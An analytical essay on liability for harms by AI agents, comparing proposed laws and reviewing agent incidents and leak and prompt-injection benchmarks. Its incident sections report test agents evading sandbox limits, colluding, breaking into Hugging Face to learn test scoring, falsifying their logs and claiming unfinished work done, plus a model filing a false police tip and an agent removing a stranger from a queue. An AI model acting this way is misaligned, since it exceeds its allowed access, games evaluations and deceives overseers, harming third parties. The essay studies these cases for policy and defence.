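The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model law for states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. It makes the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means

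- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The Act applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run and that control a model capable of harm on this scale. States can change the computing figure, which the draft puts in brackets. Like AB 316, the Act rules out the defense that the model acted autonomously.

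All the frontier developers that contributed to a model are jointly liable, so a victim can collect the whole loss from any of them, and that developer can then claim shares from the others. Deployers, cloud providers, universities, users and smaller companies that build on the model owe nothing under the Act unless a frontier developer controls them. If a small company carelessly adapted a frontier model and caused a catastrophe, the frontier developer could have to pay for all of the damage. Other laws, including negligence, would still apply to the small company. Ramakrishnan's worry about a developer that lets a university adapt its model applies here, but only to disasters, not to a single wrong diagnosis. This liability gives frontier developers a strong reason to check who adapts their models and for what purpose.

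A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot check this. The Act makes it liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or of models derived from them, within five years of release. The drafters probably meant this clause to extend liability to versions of the model made by other people. But the general rule for frontier models has no five-year limit and does not mention foreseeability, so a developer could argue that it faces less liability if it publishes its weights than if it keeps them private. A state that adopts the Act should clarify this, since publishing weights already makes harm harder to trace.

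The Act would not cover leaks, because the harm they cause, such as lost jobs, distress and exposure, is not property damage. If agents misdirected 100,000 records at a cost of $10,000 each, the Act would cover none of the $1 billion loss. The Act also does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, so a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe would still have too little reason to prevent one. Joint liability helps only if another developer in the chain has more money.

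The table ranks the laws and proposals from strictest to least strict. The last column applies each one to the patient whose record went to the wrong clinic.

| Law or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Who pays | What the claimant must show | Does the patient recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Model bill for states | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm caused by the model | No |
| CLAIM Act | Draft in the House | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Possibly, as a third party |
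| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December | Makers of products and components | A defect | Only for a diagnosed psychological injury or other covered damage |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in the Senate | Developers, sometimes deployers | A dangerous defect or a lack of reasonable care | Yes, with proof of either |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Usually a lack of reasonable care | Yes, with proof of carelessness |
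| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Draft in the Senate | Developers | Breach of a duty to users | Probably not |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill in the Senate | Developers and operators | For developers, missing safeguards; for operators, knowledge | No |

The strictest proposals are also among the narrowest. The ARCH Act applies only to disasters, and the directive does not cover privacy. The AI LEAD Act relies partly on reasonable care, but it would help the patient more than either because it counts the loss of a job as harm.

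### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by adding frontier AI to the activities they treat as abnormally dangerous. Weil thinks developers of frontier models should be treated much like the owner of a pet tiger, who must pay if it bites off someone's hand even if the owner took reasonable precautions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He wrote after OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems.

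The Restatement requires an activity to be both uncommon and highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Weil's argument on the first point is convincing, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it. He accepts that the second point is disputable. Blasting has a long record of damage that careful work did not prevent, while the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. A court would have to rely on forecasts, and judges would probably disagree about which to believe.

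Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The older Restatement supports his view because under it courts weigh an activity's value to the community against its dangers. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Calo accepts that this is harder while there is no settled standard for reasonable AI safety practice, but he expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it did in computer security.

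Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing on rogue agents that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

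The argument for strict liability is much weaker for ordinary agents such as the hospital's, which would probably fail the Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities. A court could find the training of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and still apply negligence to a hospital that runs an agent built on it. The developer would then bear the risk of disasters, but a patient harmed by the hospital's agent would still have to prove negligence to recover damages.

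In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil defends liability partly because he expects harms from AI to be concentrated and traceable, though imperfectly, to particular systems and the companies behind them. This is plausible for a cyberattack launched from a developer's own servers, but less so for leaks.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Under the malfunction doctrine, American courts let a jury infer that a product was defective, without proof of a specific defect, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the buyer does not have to find the faulty part. The doctrine grew out of a similar rule in negligence, which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it. The classic example is an 1863 English case in which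 a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, applies this reasoning to AI. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the underlying data. The AI LEAD Act contains the malfunction doctrine almost word for word, and the EU directive's presumption for obvious malfunctions has a similar effect. Ramakrishnan proposes a counterpart for negligence, in which a model's serious crimes and clear safety breaches would go straight to a jury. The claimant would no longer have to explain how the developer should have trained its model, which addresses one of Weil's main complaints.

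The result depends on how easily the developer can rebut the inference. In the hospital example, the developer has taken due care, including buying the $2 filter, and $2 of residual loss from leaks remains. If juries always accept its evidence of due care, the developer pays nothing for those leaks, as under ordinary negligence. If they never accept it, the developer pays the full $2, as under strict liability. If they side with the patient half the time, it pays $1 on average.

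| Share of remaining leaks the developer pays for | Developer's cost per task | Would it run a task worth $3? | Would it spend 50 cents to prevent $1 of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | Yes | No |
| One in four | $2.50 | Yes | No |
| Three in four | $3.50 | No | Yes |
| All | $4.00 | No | Yes |

If juries are hard to persuade, the malfunction doctrine can do much of what strict liability does to encourage precautions that courts cannot see. It also has the same drawbacks, including discouraging agents with large external benefits. Ramakrishnan could reply that his inference applies only to clear violations, so a plausible but wrong diagnosis would not trigger it.

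The doctrine fits some mistakes better than others. A car should never run a red light, so a jury can reasonably infer that one that did was defective. Careful clerks also confuse clinics with almost the same name, so that mistake is weaker evidence of a defect. A jury could easily infer a defect if the agent had sent the psychiatric history to a newspaper.

The objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose could work in a similar way. A court might compare the agent's act with what a reasonable person would have done, rather than only asking whether the company built the agent carefully. Suppose a careful clerk would have caught three in five of the wrong addresses that get past the filter. The company would then pay $1.20 of the $2 residual loss, and patients would bear the other 80 cents. This is stricter than ordinary negligence because the company pays for mistakes that no available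 software could have avoided, as long as a person would have avoided them. But the standard gets weaker as agents improve. If an agent made only mistakes that a careful clerk would also make, the company would owe nothing, however many records its agent misdirected.

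## Incidents caused by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In three smaller cases, agents sent the police a false tip, took a stranger's place in a gym queue and, in a laboratory, gave away private emails. The published accounts of all four cases are detailed enough to work out who would have paid under each liability rule.

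### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The tests measured how well agents could attack software, so OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its products. The main model was a research model that the company never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and began leaving one another messages.

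OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for ways to cheat and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Most already had answers that would have passed, so the attack did not raise their scores.

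The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes in any software it shipped. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

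OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests within days, but the managers who handled the outage did not know what the other team had seen. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, which it used on much of its training and internal coding but not on these tests.

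Under an intent-based rule, Hugging Face would probably recover nothing, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the intrusion or knew about it. The result could change if a court attributed the agents' own aims to the company, as Ayres and Balkin's presumption would allow. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part for similar reasons, but the referral agent left no such evidence.

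Hugging Face would have a good claim in negligence. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, so the failure of OpenAI's teams to talk to each other would not help it much. OpenAI could reply that it had tested the barriers around the agents, and that the agents got past them through flaws nobody had discovered. That would explain why the barriers failed, but not why the monitor was off. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident, so a court would need to know what the July version could have caught.

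Under strict liability, OpenAI would pay without any argument about monitors or warnings. This would matter to Hugging Face, which could not have known about the May warning until OpenAI published it. The sum would be the same as under negligence, though, because under both rules a company pays only for harm that happened. Suppose the cleanup cost $5 million, and one such test in ten led to an intrusion like this. Strict liability would then add $500,000 to the expected cost of each test, which is small for a company that spends billions on training models. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses are meant for such cases.

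### A false tip and a place in a queue

Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up small tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, posing as someone who had seen a person matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

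The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic would owe nothing under a rule that requires knowledge, because nobody there knew about the tip, or under negligence or strict liability, because both require damage. Whether the tip caused harm depended on the police spam filter, which Anthropic did not control. If detectives had questioned an innocent man and he had lost his job, Anthropic would have had to pay under strict liability once he proved that the tip caused the loss. Under negligence, he would also have had to show that Anthropic should have anticipated the risk of its model submitting web forms. He could argue that the company foresaw harm on live websites, since it had listed other forbidden actions. A list of permitted actions would have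 been safer, because a list of forbidden ones can easily omit something harmful.

An Australian man identified only as Andrew was using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a person's apps and accounts, to book gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent got around the limit on booking ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the customer at the head of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third, but could not put the customer back. The booking software did not check whether users were entitled to cancel other people's places.

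An intent-based rule would probably not hold Andrew liable, because he had not asked the agent to remove anyone. Under negligence, the booking company would be the obvious defendant. Andrew might be liable too, since ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, advises that a person approve any agent action that could affect other users. Strict liability would fall on Andrew or on one of the companies behind his agent, depending on how the law was written.

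In practice nobody would pay, because a place in a gym class is worth perhaps $20 and the displaced customer may never learn why it disappeared. If agents displaced 100,000 people, the harm would total about $2 million, but few of them would have reason to sue on their own. A fine could deal with such harms better than either kind of damages, if a regulator found out about them.

### Emails that agents gave away

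*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers used and attacked agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and files. In one of its eleven case studies, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email. When a researcher asked it to forward the email instead, it sent the full message, including the number. In other cases, agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners.

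If the data had belonged to a real patient and the request had come from a thief, an intent-based rule would have applied to the thief but not to whoever ran the agent. The operator would probably be liable for negligence, because checking who is asking is an obvious precaution, and more obvious since the paper appeared. Strict liability would make the operator or the developer pay even if the agent had checked and the thief had fooled it.

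This mistake differs from the referral agent's. Checking recipients against a list of approved addresses would not stop an approved correspondent from asking for too much. The agent would also have to recognize that forwarding the email reveals the number it had just refused to disclose.

| Case | Missing precaution | Intent-based rule | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Monitoring of the tests | Nobody pays, unless a court attributes the agents' aims to OpenAI | OpenAI probably pays | OpenAI pays |
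| Police tip | A limit on submitting forms | Nobody pays | Nobody pays, as there was no damage | Nobody pays, as there was no damage |
| Gym queue | A check on who can cancel a booking | Probably nobody pays | The booking company, perhaps the user | The user or a company behind the agent, if anyone sues |
| Emails, if the data had been real | A check on who is asking, and for what | The person who tricked the agent | Probably whoever ran the agent | Whoever ran or built the agent |

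### What the companies could have foreseen

Weil's case against negligence rests on harms that nobody could predict or prevent, and these four incidents are not good examples. An available precaution would probably have prevented each one. Nobody predicted the exact events, and one of the outside investigators titled her account of the intrusion *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. On these facts, Ramakrishnan's confidence in negligence looks reasonable.

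After other companies' disclosures, a developer could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect an agent in a security test to attack real systems. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the tests had left the connection on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Meta reported a similar intrusion that month.

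Under negligence, public reports of incidents raise the level of due care for the whole industry, including the company that makes the report, which gives companies a reason not to report incidents. Under strict liability, a report does not change the standard but can still lead to a claim.

The cases may also make harms look more preventable than they were. Investigators who know how an incident happened can nearly always name something that would have stopped it, but they rarely list the precautions that seemed equally sensible beforehand and would have made no difference.

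### Finding the source

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. If OpenAI had kept silent, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue under any liability rule. The police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them, 81 days after the model sent it.

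A company that looks for its own incidents can still miss them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three intrusions. In August, while collecting records for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth intrusion, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. These duties give companies little reason to search, which is expensive. Strict liability doesn't fix this, because a company that never finds an incident is unlikely to pay for it.

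Logs may be less reliable than earlier examples assumed. The agents in the OpenAI tests worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. *Agents of Chaos* reports that some agents claimed to have finished tasks when they had not. To determine whether the referral agent had confirmed an address, a court would therefore need a log that the agent could not write to. Under either rule, a liable developer that expected to rely on such a log would benefit from keeping one.

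### The cheapest way to prevent each harm

As far as anyone can tell from its own figures, OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion at the lowest cost. It already had a monitor and paid only for the computing power to run it. After the incident, it found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. But using them would have defeated part of the test's purpose, which was to find out what the models could do without safeguards. To prevent the intrusion, Hugging Face would have had to find flaws that nobody knew about.

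Before the earlier intrusions by Anthropic's models, either Anthropic or its testing partner could have checked the internet connection with almost no effort or expense. The organizations whose systems the models entered could not have known about the test. Strict liability for Anthropic would work well because Anthropic could require its partner by contract to check the connection and cover any losses.

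The gym case is different because the booking company could have prevented the harm more cheaply than anyone on the agent's side. A check on who can cancel a booking would have stopped any agent or person who tried this. If the law made only the agent's developer pay, the booking company would have less reason to add that check. A court could avoid this by keeping the booking company liable for negligence alongside the developer. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top companies usually refuse such actions, so the developer could also have helped by choosing a better model or requiring Andrew's approval before any change to another person's booking.

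### Pauses that no strict rule required

After the July intrusion, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

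Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the false tip, and in October it turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a computer-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the earlier intrusions also led to a temporary halt in training.

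In Shavell's model, a careful company under negligence has no reason to cut its activity. These pauses are consistent with the model because they were mostly a way of taking more care. OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its security and resumed some of the work under new controls.

OpenAI also had its own losses to avoid. Its agents had knocked out an internal service and taken control of a research cluster, and a company has reason to protect its own computers even without a liability rule. The hospital has no such reason to protect its patients, since a misdirected record damages nothing the hospital owns.

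OpenAI's response to the earlier warning suggests that publicity mattered as well. In early July, when the trouble affected only its own systems, OpenAI repaired them and resumed testing within days. After the public learned that its agents had attacked another company, it delayed its main training runs for weeks. But the second event was much more serious and OpenAI understood it better, so the difference is only weak evidence for the effect of reputation.

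Governments were applying pressure in the same period. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, and senators were preparing the bill on rogue agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure. That may explain why Anthropic briefed the White House about its tests on government websites, but it does not show that regulators caused the pauses. Ordinary negligence law may also have contributed to the pauses, because a second intrusion after such a clear warning could have led to punitive damages.

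Strict liability would probably have added little to these pressures. Limited internet access does not by itself harm anyone, so OpenAI might have owed no damages for the event behind the September pause. Its response makes more sense as an attempt to avoid a much larger harm, or the loss of public trust, than to save on compensation.

Reputation is a less dependable incentive for other companies. Few reporters would cover a small firm whose agent sent a few hundred medical records to the wrong people, and its customers might never hear about it. Publicity can even help a developer. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the disclosures by leading AI companies had "served as highly effective hype marketing", because they showed how capable the models were.

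### Selection and self-reporting

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody has published how many comparable tasks agents completed without trouble, so a rate cannot be calculated from that count. A developer that searches its records carefully will also report more incidents than one that does not look, so using the number of reports to measure danger would penalize the more careful company.

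Developers also control much of the evidence. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in late May. That warning is central to a negligence claim, and the public knows about it from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, though they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The Next Web reports that other researchers later accused OpenAI's agents of using at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

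Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the affected organizations, partly at their request, and says the impact was minimal. The Philadelphia police identified themselves and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The gym story depends mainly on Andrew's account, which some readers doubted because he works for a company that sells AI products.

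The July intrusion and the false tip both happened during tests, and OpenAI had deliberately left the safeguards it gives customers out of the July test. The two incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a hospital's agent would do harm. None of the cases shows how a company behaves under strict liability, because no such rule applied to these developers. Measuring the effect of strict liability would require comparing similar companies under different rules, before and after a change in the law. The EU's new product liability rules could allow a partial comparison, but not for most leaks, which they do not cover.

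## Tests of safeguards against leaks and harmful actions

Tests measure how often agents cause harm, which incident reports do not. Researchers set an agent to work among files that contain private data and count how often the data reaches someone who should not have it. A liable company needs to know how much a safeguard lowers the chance of harm, and how many more tasks go unfinished or how much more time or money they take. Researchers can measure both effects by repeating the test with the safeguard in place.

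### How often agents leak

The earliest tests only asked models for their judgment. Benchmarks from 2024 such as ConfAIde presented invented situations and checked whether a model could tell appropriate disclosures from inappropriate ones, according to *MPCI-Bench* (2026). PrivacyLens, from the same year, also had models act through software tools. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) write in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that it showed models did not always follow privacy norms they knew. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov (2025) tested web agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude and found them prone to use private details that the task did not require.

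Later tests imitate office work. *CI-Work* (2026) reports violation rates from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3. Agents leaked more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally less to outsiders than to colleagues.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks involving email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, an HR employee asks an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background check that the manager does not need. The researchers treated an item as private only if a privacy law protected it and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to privacy all agreed. The table shows eight of the twelve agents tested.

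| Agent program and model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
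| Google ADK, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K3 | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

A hospital should expect much lower leak rates, because the researchers worded the instructions to tempt agents into including too much information and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. The figures are useful for comparing agents, but they cannot be used as the probability of a leak per task in the economic model.

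The comparison shows that the choice of model is itself a safeguard. In OpenClaw, replacing Kimi K3 with GPT-6 Astra cut the share of tasks with a leak from 88% to 37%, while the share of completed tasks fell by less than three percentage points. The program around the model also matters. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points lower in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. Both the model's developer and the company that builds the agent around it can therefore reduce leaks, which makes it harder to identify one of them as the cheapest cost avoider.

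The agents leaked the most sensitive data least often. On average, the twelve agents leaked 85% of the personal preferences they should have protected and 77% of the booking details, but 29% of the Social Security numbers and 17% of the credit card details. A strictly liable operator would welcome this pattern, since a leaked card number usually costs more than a leaked hotel preference. But 17% is still a high rate for credit card details, even on tasks chosen to be difficult.

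### Instructions, training, filters and approval

The simplest safeguard is a sentence in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that models leaked less on PrivacyLens when prompted to reason about contextual integrity first. They also became less helpful, but a combined measure of leaks and helpfulness improved.

Prompts work less well against someone who is trying to get the data. Shim and colleagues examined a detailed prompt that takes the agent through identity and consent checks. With this prompt, the agent leaked 2% to 3% of the private items under the attacks that the prompt's designers had found, but 44% to 76% under three new attacks. The model itself decides whether a request calls for the checks, based on text that the attacker wrote.

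Training makes agents less vulnerable on average to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, but it does not remove the weakness. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often under these attacks than a model from four months earlier. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers always defeated a combination of two defenses that rely on training. Attackers in the same study defeated twelve other defenses about as easily.

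Filters restrict what the agent can read or do. One filter removes every tool that the task does not need, so an agent summarizing a document cannot also send money. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks with planted attacks. The filter reduced successful attacks on an agent running GPT-4o from 152 to 20. It cannot stop attacks that misuse a tool the task does need, such as email.

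The remaining option is for the agent to ask a person. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as requests pile up. The 93% alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. The rule for when an agent should ask depends on the share of errors that staff catch, which an approval rate does not measure.

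*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests a way to measure how well reviewers catch an agent's wrong proposals. The operator mixes deliberately wrong proposals in with the real ones, blocks the wrong ones before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewers notice. As with a developer's own tests, a strictly liable operator gains more from this test than an operator under negligence, which only has to ask for approval.

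### How information-flow control works

With information-flow control, an ordinary program, rather than the model, decides whether each outgoing action is allowed. The program tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and it checks every action against fixed rules. For the referral agent, this would work in three steps.

1. The program labels each item as it comes in. One label lists the permitted readers: the hospital and the heart clinic for the cardiac history, the hospital alone for the psychiatric notes. The other label states whether the source is trusted. The doctor's instruction is trusted, while an email from outside is not, because anyone could have written it.
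2. The program carries the labels along. Whatever the agent makes from several items gets the strictest combination of their labels. Only people allowed to read every ingredient may read the result, and one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted.
3. The program checks each action before it happens. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader. Under the integrity rule, it may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

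If the agent wrote a summary from the whole record, the permitted readers would be

{hospital, heart clinic} ∩ {hospital} = {hospital}

so the program would block the summary from going to the clinic. A summary of the cardiac history alone could go.

Once an agent has read one email from outside, everything it does afterwards is labelled untrusted, and the program would block nearly all of it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. One model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other, which cannot use tools, reads the outside text and returns values such as a name or an address. The software that runs the plan records each value's sources and permitted readers, and applies the rules before every tool call. A planted instruction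 can corrupt a value but not add a step to the plan.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading. The model can read a variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. It can also have a separate model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and a yes-or-no answer carries too little information to contain a hidden instruction.

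Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the plan before any of it runs. Their software can prove, for example, that a security agent will never isolate a computer until it has confirmed which one. A hospital could use the same kind of check to guarantee that its agent never sends a record before asking someone to confirm the address. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it considers paths through the plan that would never occur.

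### Security and completed tasks

On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when its rules were switched on. Without them, it let 21 attacks through, about as many as the tool filter. Running GPT-4o, FIDES completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent: 59% versus 75% of office tasks, 41% versus 70% of travel tasks, 53% versus 99% of banking tasks, and 48% versus 93% of tasks in the messaging service Slack. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, so a better model can make up for some of the tasks lost to the safeguard.

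Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, while Kolluri and colleagues report losses of up to 30% for systems of this kind. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent on the median task, and that a simple filter gave similar or better security with far fewer input tokens.

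Kolluri and colleagues object that comparisons of completed tasks overstate the unprotected agent's performance, since in practice it stops to ask a person before any consequential action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running o3-mini finished without any approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24%, and adding labels raised this to 36%. FIDES finished 50%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59%, because it tells the model the rules so that the model can plan with them in mind. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for an outside email once, instead of asking them to approve each of ten actions that the email calls for.

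Shim and colleagues built a system called Flowseal to stop agents from giving private data to people who ask for it. It labels records by owner and inspects everything the agent writes or shares. In their tests, 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked. The agent completed 72% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for the best rival defense.

Flowsh, another Microsoft system, covers agents that type commands into a computer, where nobody can predict what a command will do. It runs each command in isolation, records which files and websites the command reads, and holds back any change or message that breaks the rules until a person approves it. Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once planted text reached it.

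| System | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Attacks that succeed, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 100% |
| Typical fixed restrictions | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 8% |
| Strict fixed restrictions | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent, not on commands | 61% | 1.8 | 35% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0% |

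With approvals, no attack succeeded under any system, but only because Kim and colleagues assumed that the reviewer never makes mistakes. They have not tested whether the information Flowsh shows helps real reviewers decide.

Flowsh hinders the agent almost only when a task combines confidential data with outside text. On those tasks, the agent completed 21 of 27 runs and needed about 2.5 approvals for each. Without approvals, it completed only six of the 27. When every input came from a trusted source, it completed all 18 runs without asking for approval. A hospital could therefore let the agent handle letters from its own doctors almost freely and expect to pay for supervision when letters come from elsewhere.

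### Guarantees and averages

Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached the model when nobody was there to approve actions. The test alone is weak evidence, since a true failure rate of up to 7% is compatible with this result. The design is stronger evidence, because the program checks the same rule every time, whatever the model writes, so another thousand attacks of the same kind should fail too. Safeguards that rely on a prompt or on training the model work only on average, and an attacker can search for the cases where they fail.

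The difference matters most for acts that cannot be undone. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes records, a developer would have needed about 2.7 million error-free trials before letting it act alone. No benchmark includes nearly that many. A rule that blocks deletion doesn't need these trials, but someone has to write the rule correctly.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES prevents secret data from flowing directly to people who are not allowed to read it, but an outsider can still draw conclusions from what the agent does. For example, someone who saw the agent contact a psychiatric clinic about a patient would learn something even if the agent sent no records. Flowsh allows or blocks each command as a whole, so it may block a harmless message because the same command had opened a confidential file.

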